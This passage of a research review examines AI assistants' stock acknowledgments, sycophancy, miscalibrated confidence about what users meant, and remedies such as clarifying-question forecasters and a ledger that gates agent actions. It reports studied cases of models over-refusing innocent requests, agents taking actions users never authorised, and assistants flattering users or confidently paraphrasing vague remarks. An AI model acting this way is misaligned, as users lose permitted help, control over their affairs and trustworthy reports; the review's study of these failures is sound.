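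The students did not rate the chatbots significantly differently on helpfulness or reliability, although a sample of 24 could easily miss a modest difference. They did notice some differences, and rated the corrective chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and improving their work. But some blamed themselves for the poorer results. One student thought the session with the sycophantic chatbot had gone badly because they had asked uninformed questions.

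Users who already know the answer can more easily catch unearned agreement. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions about ChatGPT from the second half of 2025. One user proposed deliberately weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT supported them all. Others compared its answers with those of other models, or saw it reverse its position when they reworded a question. Noshin and colleagues searched for posts containing words associated with sycophancy, so their data can't show what proportion of users detect it.

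The students in *Invisible Saboteurs* had fewer ways to run such checks. They used the chatbot because they didn't know what was wrong with the program, so they had trouble judging whether the chatbot was right to agree with them.

Users can become more suspicious once they recognize a stock phrase. One of the students said, "the agreement makes me take things with a grain of salt". Interviewees who repeatedly heard "wow, that's interesting" from the voice interviewer similarly doubted that it was paying attention. An acknowledgment might reduce checking at first but increase it after many repetitions, which is another reason to test the phrase directly.

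### What users gain

Users sometimes want acknowledgment from a conversation. In the PAIR study, people said they felt understood when the agent clarified their situation and acknowledged their emotion before giving advice. Fourteen of the 19 participants valued the agent's clarifying and follow-up questions. Another participant said that "sometimes you just want something to listen to you".

Mood also improved slightly more in sessions where users felt better understood. The correlation was 0.134, so perceived understanding accounted for less than 2% of the variation in mood improvement between sessions. Quan and colleagues had no comparison group, so the improvement might have come from putting a problem into words or from the passing of time. One participant said that writing a problem down made it feel smaller.

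Some people seek reassurance from AI assistants because they get little of it elsewhere. Noshin and colleagues found that Reddit users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted affirming replies. The researchers argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Some users in the same discussions worried about becoming dependent on ChatGPT's approval. Users' own accounts can't establish whether the reassurance helped over time.

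A friendly tone may also encourage people to ask questions, as two of the students in *Invisible Saboteurs* said it did for them. This could matter for beginners, who may otherwise keep a misunderstanding to themselves.

It is less certain that acknowledgment keeps people talking at length. In the two-week PAIR study, users' descriptions of events became 3.4% shorter each day, or about a third shorter overall, while their helpfulness ratings rose slightly. Some had learned how little detail the agent needed, but one shared less because its advice had become repetitive. Nine users reported that their corrections didn't last or that they had stopped making them, so a user who no longer objects may have given up on correcting the agent.

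When an assistant seems to understand, users may tell it more. Cao and colleagues found that contextual, in-depth understanding and useful help led people to disclose highly sensitive information. The extra detail can improve the assistant's answer, but it also gives the company that runs the assistant more private information. All the interviewees had previously perceived empathy from a chatbot, so other users may be more guarded. Those who disclosed more mostly believed the empathy was simulated, which suggests that reminding people they are talking to a machine would not be enough to protect their privacy.

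## What does an acknowledgment imply about the model's confidence?

"Got it" implies that the assistant is confident it has understood the request, not that its answer will be right. Most tests of overconfidence measure confidence in the answer. The few that measure confidence in the interpretation suggest that models often settle on one interpretation with more confidence than their accuracy justifies.

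### Measuring calibration

A speaker is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of those answers are correct.

A common measure is expected calibration error, which Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used to compare models' confidence with people's confidence in them. They sorted answers into bands by confidence, found the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

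expected calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band × |average confidence − accuracy|)

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It gives 60 of them with 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), and it gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 right (65%). It is overconfident by 15 points in one band and underconfident by 5 in the other:

0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.11

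A well-calibrated confidence score may still not be useful. This model got 71 of its 100 answers right, so it could have reduced its calibration error to zero by claiming 71% confidence every time, but then users couldn't tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with a score called AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

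### Confidence in the reading and in the answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant to "clean up" a contact list. The assistant gives a 60% probability to the reading that they want duplicates removed and 40% to the reading that they want the formatting fixed. It removes the duplicates. If that is what the user meant, the result will satisfy them 95% of the time. If they meant the formatting, it will satisfy them only 5% of the time. With these invented numbers, the overall chance of success is:

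0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.59

Suppose an assistant says "Got it" and claims to be 95% confident, but its interpretation of the request is only 60% likely to be correct. Its claim would be justified if it knew what the user wanted. Because it treats its interpretation as certain, it is overconfident by 36 points.

Better skills would hardly help, since even perfect duplicate removal would raise the assistant's overall success only from 59% to 62%. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) makes the general point that a request can be ill-posed even when the assistant can carry out every reasonable interpretation of it.

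Suppose another assistant receives a clear tax question and has a 59% chance of answering it correctly because it doesn't know the rules well. Its overall confidence should be the same, but asking the user what they meant would achieve nothing, so the assistant can't choose how to respond from the 59% figure alone. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking for clarification or declining to answer when a request is ambiguous, and hedging or using tools when the model lacks knowledge.

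### When is a clarifying question worth its cost?

In the contact-list example, suppose the user answers a clarifying question clearly, and the assistant can then do either job with 95% success. Asking raises the chance of success from 59% to 95%, a gain of 36 points. The gain shrinks as one reading becomes more likely. If *p* is the probability of the likelier reading, it is:

0.95 − [0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)] = 0.90(1 − *p*)

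| Probability of the likelier reading | Success without asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 59% | 36 points |
| 0.80 | 77% | 18 points |
| 0.90 | 86% | 9 points |
| 0.99 | 94.1% | 0.9 points |

A question is worth asking if this gain, multiplied by the time a failure would waste, exceeds the time it takes to answer the question. Suppose that answering takes the user one minute and a failure wastes 30 minutes. If the more likely reading has a probability of 0.60, asking saves 10.8 minutes on average, so it is worth the minute. If the probability is 0.99, asking saves only about 16 seconds on average, so it is not.

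The same question isn't worth asking if the user would spot the mistake at once and could fix it in two minutes, because asking would save an average of only 43 seconds, even at 0.60. So a good assistant may guess what someone wants in a first draft but should ask before it deletes anything.

The calculation also assumes that the two readings require different responses. Nahum and colleagues give the example of "What is the tallest building in the world?" Someone might measure to the tip or to the highest occupied floor, but if the same building is tallest either way, the assistant can name it. The difference might matter later, for instance if the user then asks how tall it is.

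Missing details vary in the same way. *LHAW* (2026) has agents attempt tasks without certain details. It calls a detail "outcome-critical" if agents consistently fail without it, and classes others as benign.

A missing detail can be harder to notice than an ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that the wording of an ambiguous request contains the competing readings, whereas a request that omits something may read clearly. For example, someone might ask for a safe dose of a medicine without giving the patient's weight. A model can assume a typical weight without saying so and answer confidently, and the user may not know that weight matters.

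### Why confidence scores miss ambiguity

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence by looking at the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer, by asking it the same question repeatedly and checking whether its answers agree, or by asking it how confident it is. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 such methods on GPT-4.1 and four open models.

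They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single correct answer, and another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," had several. The third omitted so much that nobody could answer it without clarification, so only a request for clarification counted as correct.

The researchers scored each method by discarding the answers it rated least certain and measuring how much the quality of the rest improved. A score of 1 is the best possible, and 0 is no better than discarding answers at random. On clear questions with one answer, the methods scored between 0.45 and 0.64, averaged across the models. When the researchers mixed in the ambiguous questions, every method did worse, and scores fell to between 0.34 and 0.45.

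The models almost never asked for clarification. They picked one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence, so the methods tended to rate these answers as more certain than ordinary wrong answers. Checking whether repeated answers agree fails for the same reason. If an assistant always takes Ruth's "back an hour" to mean earlier, it will say nine o'clock every time, even if she meant later.

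Questions with several correct answers cause the opposite problem. A model that could name ten desert animals might give each a probability of 10%, and a method based only on the chosen answer's probability would wrongly suggest that the model doesn't know an answer.

To make the questions ambiguous, the researchers removed details until the questions were unanswerable, so the drop might be smaller with ordinary requests. The researchers also didn't test reasoning models. But the problem extends beyond their questions. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that methods based on agreement are guaranteed to track gaps in a model's knowledge only when the question has no ambiguity.

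Nahum and colleagues therefore estimate confidence in the reading without looking at answers. For a question such as "When did the series The Office end?", a model lists possible clarifications, such as the American or the British version. The method groups those that mean the same thing and uses entropy to measure how evenly the probability is spread across the groups. For two readings, entropy runs from 0 bits, when one is certain, to 1 bit, when they are equally likely. The 60–40 split in the contact-list example has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so it is nearly as uncertain as a coin toss.

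Across three collections of questions, their best version separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. It also needed far less computation. But 0.633 isn't far above chance (0.5), so an assistant that used this score to decide when to ask for clarification would often ask needlessly or fail to ask when it should.

### How sure are models that they know what someone meant?

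Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured a model's confidence in its interpretation more directly. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person could see a target pattern and an AI model could see 24 similar pieces. The person described a piece, for example as "the pink spiral piece", and the model had to find and place it. Placing a piece is easy, so the hard part was mostly working out which piece the person meant.

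The researchers compared two measures of GPT-4.1's confidence across 554 placements. The first was the probability it gave to the piece as it made the move. The second came from separately prompting it to estimate how likely each available piece was to be the right one.

| Measure | Average confidence | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability as it made the move | 97% | 53% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
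| Probability when asked separately | 55% | 53% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

GPT-4.1 acted as if it were almost certain of its placements, but gave a much more realistic estimate of its overall accuracy when asked separately. Asking hardly improved its ability to distinguish right placements from wrong ones, so an assistant could correctly estimate that it is right about half the time and still not identify which placements to ask about.

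Poor vision, rather than a misreading of the description, caused some of the mistakes. When the researchers described the pieces in text instead of showing pictures, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 53% to 66% on the turns they could compare, but it still misidentified about a third of the pieces.

Vague instructions made the models less certain, as they should. When Poelitz and colleagues instead replaced distinctive pieces with lookalikes in stages, each stage lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 by 12 to 25 points. Vaguer instructions reduced accuracy by a comparable amount, but the lookalikes raised the models' uncertainty only about a fifth as much. A model often moved its confidence from the right piece to a wrong one instead of dividing it among the lookalikes.

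The models also rarely asked which piece the person meant. When they saw pictures, GPT-4.1 asked in 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-5 in 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were reasonably well placed, since it asked in 22.3% of the turns where the model in the original recording had chosen wrongly and 11.1% of those where that model had chosen correctly. This pattern disappeared when the pieces were described in text.

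### Confident paraphrases of vague remarks

An assistant can also hide its uncertainty by paraphrasing a vague remark as a definite factual claim. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) calls this overconfident paraphrase. It was the largest class of failure the paper found in AI meeting assistants, which answer questions about what people said in a meeting. The original remark might, for example, refer only to "this" or call something "too great".

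Suppose a designer looks at a sketch and says "this is too great", meaning the button is too large. An assistant that reports "the designer thought the price was too high" has chosen a reading the transcript doesn't support.

Khairy and colleagues at Microsoft tested three OpenAI models on 20 meeting transcripts. Their system wrote questions that a participant might naturally ask, graded the answers, and used the results to choose questions more likely to expose failures. A language model classified 286 of the 1,049 failures (27.3%) as overconfident paraphrases. The assistants made these mistakes even though they had been instructed to be honest about uncertainty.

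The 27.3% is a share of failures, not of all answers. The search found failures in 5.2% of answers from GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1% from GPT-4.1 and 15.3% from GPT-4.1-mini. Overconfident paraphrases therefore made up roughly 1.5%, 2.5% and 4.3% of all answers, based on their share of each model's failures. These figures are probably higher than in normal use, because the search was designed to find failures. In a separate comparison, it found failures in 7.1% of answers, while a version that chose the type of question at random found them in 2.9%.

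GPT-5.2-chat, the stronger model, made fewer mistakes than GPT-4.1-mini, but overconfident paraphrase made up a similar share of each model's mistakes (29.4% and 28.3%). In another 13.4% of all mistakes, the model presented something as decided when people in the meeting had only discussed it.

Ruth could correct a wrong paraphrase of her own request, but someone who reads a meeting summary may not have been at the meeting. A wrong paraphrase can then leave them worse off than the original wording, "This is too great," which at least shows that something is unclear.

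### How people interpret confident language

Users don't normally see a model's probabilities, so they have to judge its confidence from its words. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well 301 participants could do this. Each read questions with a model's answers and explanations, then estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

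People generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. People's estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' probabilities. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the models' explanations didn't convey it.

The overestimates partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People used to better answers would expect more. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people had trouble telling good answers from bad ones.

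In another experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose with each stronger phrase. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Participants saw these phrases regardless of how confident the model was. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's confidence. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The questions had definite answers, so the phrases expressed confidence in the answer. A model whose "I am sure" is well calibrated on such questions can still misread an ambiguous request.

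Small differences in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different introductions.

| Introduction to the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The list doesn't include "Got it" or "I understand". People might treat those as signs of confidence too, but these results can't show how strong the effect would be.

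#### Hedges in the wrong places

Poelitz and colleagues tested phrases about the reading itself. They showed 210 people recorded turns from the puzzle and asked whether they would accept the model's placement. Most participants couldn't see which piece the model had chosen, so they had to rely on its message. The model was right in only about 36% of these turns.

| Message | Accepted correct placements | Accepted wrong placements | How confident the model sounded (0–100) |
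|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 85.5 |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 85.7 |
| With a description, and hedges on about half the wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 58.5 |
| With a description, and hedges when the model was unsure | 60% | 50% | 56.6 |

People accepted wrong placements as readily as correct ones with the original messages, which often repeated the person's vague words. A precise description didn't make the model sound any less confident, but it helped because people could compare it with what they had asked for.

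Hedges helped more when the researchers put them only on placements they knew to be wrong, but no real assistant could do that. When they used the model's uncertainty to decide where to hedge, 69% of the hedges fell on wrong placements. About 64% of all placements were wrong, so a hedge was only weak evidence of an error. People responded to the hedges anyway and rejected more of the correct placements. They were judging recordings, so they might behave differently if they could ask the model what it meant.

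The last two rows show why sounding less sure isn't enough. The model sounded about equally hesitant in both, but people made much better decisions when its hesitation coincided with its mistakes.

### How sycophancy distorts stated confidence

Users know what they meant but can be wrong about facts, so an objection should affect a model's confidence in its interpretation of the request and its confidence in its answer differently. If users object to right and wrong answers equally often, an objection is no evidence of whether the answer is right, and a model that was 90% confident in the answer should remain so.

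A sycophantic model gives such objections too much weight. If it adopts the user's answer and states it with the same confidence as before, its confidence no longer indicates how likely the answer is to be right.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides some evidence that training can make a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. The researchers compared three models, including one fine-tuned to be sycophantic and one fine-tuned neutrally. They then applied a statistical correction to bring each model's confidence into line with its accuracy. The sycophantic model needed the largest correction, and some systematic error remained afterwards. Because this model was deliberately trained to be sycophantic, the result does not show how much ordinary preference optimization distorts confidence.

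*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy, in which a model defers to the user, from changes in confidence caused by the model's own earlier answers. Its experiment separates the two by using follow-up questions that ask for more detail without agreeing or disagreeing. An assistant could also grow more certain of a misreading because it has already written three replies based on it, even if the user has never endorsed it.

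### Do models register ambiguity they don't mention?

Models can often identify an ambiguous question when asked to. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When simply given the questions to answer, even the models that sought clarification most did so only about 5% of the time. Giving them relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

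That gap overstates how well the models recognised ambiguity. Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct judgements may reflect a general tendency to label questions that way. Answering directly was not always a mistake, either. Without the passages, the models' average accuracy was 46% on the ambiguous questions and 54% on the clear ones, so their guess about the meaning was often acceptable. The models were also old by 2026, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the strongest.

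In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal activity of three small open models as they read questions, before they replied. The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from this activity whether a question was ambiguous. On new questions, the probes were right 91% to 97% of the time.

Most of the signal came from very few neurons, which are individual values in the model's internal activity. One was enough in Mistral and Gemma, and three in Llama. To see whether these neurons affected behaviour, the researchers altered them while the models processed ambiguous questions that they had always answered directly. Mistral and Gemma then asked for clarification or declined to answer in 12% to 24% of cases, and Llama did so in about half.

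*Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) also found that clear and ambiguous medical questions produce patterns of activity that a simple classifier can separate.

These results show that the models' activity contains information their replies leave out, but the probes may be detecting something simpler than ambiguity. In the study of small models, each clear question was a more detailed version of an ambiguous one, so "Who was the president in 1989?" became "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" A probe could do well by detecting the extra detail, even if the model never represented two readings of the ambiguous question. A better test would include short, clear questions and long, ambiguous ones.

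The model may also have no doubt to express. When Poelitz and colleagues added lookalikes to the puzzle, the models became less accurate but still gave high confidence estimates, even when asked for them directly. The researchers didn't look for signs of ambiguity inside the models, so they can't rule out a signal that the models didn't report. But a model that has settled on the wrong pink spiral may say "Got it" without showing doubt in its words or its stated probabilities.

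## What reduces false signs of understanding?

The remedies with the best results change how an assistant handles a request rather than what it says about understanding it. Banning "You're absolutely right" may only produce a different phrase, and telling an assistant to ask more questions produces many badly placed ones. Keeping a record of what the user had agreed to and checking it before acting cut unauthorised actions by more than half in every configuration that Chen and colleagues tested. None of the experiments below measured whether "I understand" became a better sign of understanding.

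### Banning the phrase

Programmers who use the Cursor code editor have tried telling its models not to say "You're absolutely right." In *How to stop cursor from saying "You're absolutely right"?*, one user had banned the phrase in the editor's standing rules and sometimes repeated the ban in requests, but the phrase kept appearing. Another user's model said "Right on!" instead.

In a second forum thread, *You're absolutely right!*, one user reported "a bit of success" with a rule that forbade such openings and told the model to be critical. Another user had written a much longer set of rules, which told the model to review a claim before acknowledging that the user was right, and to acknowledge it only mildly. This user said even the full set often wasn't enough, perhaps because the project's instructions were already very long.

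These are anecdotes, and people whose bans worked have less reason to post about them. But even if a ban worked perfectly, users would know little more about whether the model had understood them. In the earlier calculation, hearing "Got it" raised the probability of understanding by only one percentage point, so users would lose almost no information if the model never said it. A substitute phrase that the model used just as freely would be equally uninformative.

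A ban could still help if users read too much into the phrase, though nobody has tested this. It could also affect what the model writes next. According to the forum post with the long rules, strong agreement at the start of a reply makes it harder for the model to stay critical later. This is plausible because a model continues from its own text, but the post is weak evidence.

Developers can also change a model's stock phrases for all users at once. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced teasers such as "If you want…". The notes don't include how often these teasers appeared before and after the update.

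Replacing the phrase with something the user can check may be more useful. Since March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking has been able to show ChatGPT users a plan while it works, so they can redirect it before it finishes. A plan, like a paraphrase, gives one specific reading of the request. In the puzzle experiment described earlier, precise descriptions helped people reject wrong placements. However, a plan shows only how the model has read the request, not whether the model will act on that reading. The coding agents in *TellOnce* sometimes repeated a user's rule in their plans and then broke it.

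### Telling the model to ask and acknowledge more

In *Grounding Gaps*, Shaikh and colleagues tried a broader instruction. They had listed the ways GPT-3.5 fell short of human supporters, and to correct these they prompted it to ask clarifying questions when necessary, use follow-up questions to continue the conversation, and acknowledge the other person to show empathy. They then repeated the emotional-support test.

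| | Share of turns, original prompt | Share of turns, new prompt | Share of turns, human supporters | Agreement on placement (kappa), original | Agreement on placement (kappa), new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 10.8% | 42.3% | 27.9% | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Acknowledgments | 1.1% | 2.5% | 12.9% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Clarifying questions | 0% | 1.2% | 3.1% | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Shaikh and colleagues describe the improvement in placement as minimal. For follow-up questions that seems too harsh, because kappa doubled and the margins of error don't overlap. But it doubled because GPT-3.5 asked so much more often. With the new prompt, chance agreement with the human supporter was 0.534, so the actual agreement was:

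0.534 + 0.264 × (1 − 0.534) ≈ 0.657

Given how often the model and the supporter each asked follow-up questions, this means that both asked one in about 18% of turns. The same calculation gives 5% for the original prompt. The model's rate of asking rose from 18% to 64% at points where the supporter had asked a question, and from 8% to 34% where the supporter had done something else. The instruction made the model ask four times as often, but no more selectively, since the share of its questions that came where the supporter had also asked went from about 47% to 42%.

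The negative kappa for clarifying questions is weak evidence that the model asks them at the wrong times, because it asked at most about a dozen. Shaikh and colleagues call the result worse than chance, and it implies that none of the model's questions came where the supporter had asked one. But the supporters asked for clarification in only 3% of turns, so a dozen questions placed at random would usually miss all of those turns too.

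The prompt asked for acknowledgments, but they hardly increased. GPT-5.4 did much better when Qi gave it a narrower instruction to favour minimal responses. The newer model and the narrower instruction could both have contributed.

### Predicting which requests need a question

A better prompt would tell the model to ask only when a question is likely to help. In *Navigating Rifts*, Shaikh and colleagues built a forecaster, a program that predicts this before the assistant replies. One reason to act early is that trouble tends to continue. In the WildChat logs, a user's first message had a 12% chance of being a repair or restatement. After one such message, the next had a 30% chance of being another. Early failures may cause later ones, or some requests may be hard throughout.

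To train the forecaster, the researchers inserted a marker after each user message to show what kind of message the same user sent next. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, then learned to predict these markers. Given a new request, it estimates how likely the user is to correct the assistant, ask it for clarification, or ask a follow-up question. It doesn't see the assistant's reply, so it is meant to identify requests that would cause difficulty whatever the assistant said.

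This is hard to predict. The forecaster's AUC was 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a few examples, scored 0.51.

The RIFTS benchmark contains 1,740 real requests, chosen because they had the strongest predictions among those the forecaster got right. An assistant gets credit for taking the initiative before the user has to.

| What the user was likely to do next | Example of a request | Reply that earns credit |
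|---|---|---|
| Correct or restate the request | "I need to remove a heart" | A clarifying question |
| Ask for clarification | "What causes tailbone pain?" | A clarifying question |
| Ask a follow-up question | What to do when unprepared a week before a powerlifting meet | A follow-up question |
| None of these | Convert one Rust data type to another | An answer with neither kind of question |

Standard models averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three kinds of reply. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question but only 2% of the rest. Each row had the same number of requests, so an assistant that never asked anything would score about 25%. The models scored below chance because they hardly ever asked, not because they asked at the wrong moments. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did no better than GPT-4o.

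Shaikh and colleagues then used the forecaster to decide when to instruct the model to ask for clarification or a follow-up. With this help, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54%, more than double any standard model's score.

That gain is less impressive than it looks. Half the requests called for a clarifying question, so an assistant that always asked one would score about 50%. The benchmark also favours the forecaster, because another forecaster of the same design selected the requests. On ordinary requests, where its AUC was 0.61, the forecaster would often prompt a needless question or miss a necessary one.

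Some of the expected questions are also debatable. For example, a direct answer about the common causes of tailbone pain might suit many users better than a question about their symptoms. The models all date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a baseline for newer assistants to beat but don't show how those assistants perform.

Shaikh and colleagues warn that asking more questions may also lead people to disclose sensitive information. In *Is That Clear?*, people checked answers less carefully after clarifying questions, so an assistant that asks good questions still needs to get the rest of the answer right.

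### Discarding the wrong reading

A model that has misread a request needs to discard that reading when the user corrects it. Lin and colleagues tested an explicit rollback, an instruction to drop all earlier assumptions after a clarification and rebuild the work from the clarified request. In their memo example, the assistant would start a new draft for the engineers instead of adding root causes to the board's draft.

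The rollback removed all measured traces of the old reading, and the success rate rose from 17.5% to 27.5%. These rates are consistent with 7 and 11 successes out of 40 trials each, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Most attempts still failed after the rollback, which suggests stale assumptions were only one of the difficulties.

Lin and colleagues also compared four policies for replying to an ambiguous request. Under the last policy, the assistant first settles what the user means and then works from the clarified request.

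| Policy | Committed to a wrong reading | Traces of the old reading (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Two phases | 0% | 0.00 |

Listing assumptions lets the user see a wrong one, but the assistant still acts on it. Asking first prevented wrong commitments, but some traces of the old reading remained. The order of the results is consistent with the idea that an assistant should both ask and start afresh. But each policy apparently had only about ten trials, and Lin and colleagues present the results as checks on their explanation, not as proof that a prompt solves the problem. Every request in the test was ambiguous, so we can't tell from the results how many needless questions these policies would add in ordinary use.

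Writing down the state of the conversation isn't enough to prevent the error. In a larger comparison, Lin and colleagues had models keep a ledger with a single current account of what the user wanted. The average trace score, where higher is worse, rose from 0.177 with the plain history to 0.295 with the ledger, probably because the model had to record a guess as if the user had settled it. Listing several possible readings without a way to eliminate them raised the score further, to 1.029. Tracking five readings instead of one raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 4.7% to 19.1% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 22.6% to 5.0%.

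Lin and colleagues therefore sketch a system that also records which assumptions remain uncertain. It would ask a question only if an unresolved detail could change the answer by more than a set amount. When the user replied, it would discard any interpretation the reply contradicted and write a new answer from the rest. This resembles the earlier calculation of when a question is worth asking. Lin and colleagues haven't built the full system.

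#### Explaining helps more than objecting

Users can help a model revise its interpretation of a request. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 398 requests that looked harmful but had an innocent purpose. In one, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media and later explains that it is for a marketing course. The researchers listed the harmless information each user needed and measured how much of it each model provided.

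| Condition | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 31% | 23% | 23% |
| Whole conversation, user only objects, rewords or stalls | 43% | 31% | 31% |
| Whole conversation, user explains the purpose | 65% | 51% | 57% |
| Single reply, purpose stated at the start | 63% | 49% | 52% |

The fairest comparison is between the two middle rows, because longer conversations give a model more chances to cover the checklist. Explaining the purpose added 20 to 26 percentage points over objecting or rewording, so models can use a clarification, at least when they start out too cautious. Some models responded to the explanation by reusing earlier answers, a failure that a friendly acknowledgment could easily hide.

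The models' replies were also less safe when users explained themselves. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, where 4 or above counted as harmful, GPT-5.4's worst reply in a conversation averaged 2.7 when users explained themselves and 2.1 when they didn't. Gemini's averages were 3.6 and 2.8. The simulated users were all honest, whereas a real assistant can't be sure that a stated purpose is true.

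### Recording what the user accepted

Chen and colleagues designed the Grounding Layer for the personal agents that mistook ignored proposals for standing instructions. It works alongside an existing model and memory system and requires no training. It has three parts:

- A ledger lists each proposed arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, any limits the user set, and the dialogue that supports the entry. An agent's proposal stays "pending" until the user accepts it.
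- An execution gate runs before any action with outside effects, such as sending a message. The model finds the relevant ledger entry, and fixed rules then allow the action or require the agent to ask first.
- A provenance check searches the original conversation for proposals or changes that the ledger missed.

In the earlier invitation example, the ledger would list the ignored offer as pending, so the gate should stop the agent from accepting the colleague's birthday invitation without asking. Unlike the ledger that Lin and colleagues tested, this one can record that a matter is still open.

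Chen and colleagues tested the layer with two models and five kinds of memory. As before, an agent got credit for a scenario only if it got both versions right, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored zero.

| Memory | Both versions right, DeepSeek | Both versions right, Qwen | Unauthorised actions, DeepSeek | Unauthorised actions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.06 → 0.56 | 0.13 → 0.49 | 0.51 → 0.13 | 0.53 → 0.12 |
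| Mem0 | 0.07 → 0.37 | 0.13 → 0.49 | 0.22 → 0.09 | 0.39 → 0.10 |
| A-Mem | 0.13 → 0.43 | 0.09 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.11 | 0.55 → 0.10 |
| MemOS | 0.21 → 0.44 | 0.13 → 0.41 | 0.33 → 0.08 | 0.57 → 0.09 |
| LangMem | 0.17 → 0.36 | 0.21 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.09 | 0.44 → 0.08 |

The scores improved in all ten combinations, and unauthorised actions fell to between 8% and 13% of the cases where the agent should have held back. With the layer, every agent scored above the 0.25 expected from random guessing, but most still got at least half the pairs wrong.

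#### Is the ledger or the checking responsible?

The layer both keeps better records and enforces rules, so Chen and colleagues used the MemOS memory system to compare it with a version that had the same rules and access to the original dialogue, but no ledger. For DeepSeek, the ledger raised the score from 0.27 to 0.44, a statistically significant gain. For Qwen, the score rose only from 0.36 to 0.41, which could be chance. Much of the benefit can therefore come from making the agent check before it acts.

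Better records alone don't fully solve the problem. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave DeepSeek a correct statement of which proposals the user had accepted, with no gate to enforce it. The model scored 0.43, which rose to 0.73 when the researchers turned on its reasoning. When it had the full conversation but no such statement, reasoning raised its score only from 0.06 to 0.16. The model apparently needed an explicit statement of what the user had accepted before reasoning could help much.

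Agents also have to notice when a user agrees to only part of a suggestion. In one scenario, an agent suggests turning on video for future calls, and the user replies, "Yeah, for calls with Leah only." Given the full history, all four models correctly set up a video call with Leah, but three also set one up with the user's editor, Priya. In the MemOS comparison, the ledger raised DeepSeek's score on such cases from 0.37 to 0.57, while Qwen's score fell from 0.60 to 0.57.

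The main drawback is extra work before each consequential action, for the system and sometimes for the user. If the ledger still lists tacitly accepted proposals as pending, the agent will ask needlessly. The layer also depends on the model to match each action with the right ledger entry. If the gate fails, the action goes ahead, though for payments a developer might prefer the action to be blocked.

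### Training on whole conversations

Prompts and gates correct a model from outside. Training could instead teach it to value a question before a confident guess. *CollabLLM* (2025) changes what the training rewards, so that a reply earns credit for where it leads. After each candidate reply, the method simulates how the conversation might continue, then scores the whole conversation against the user's goal:

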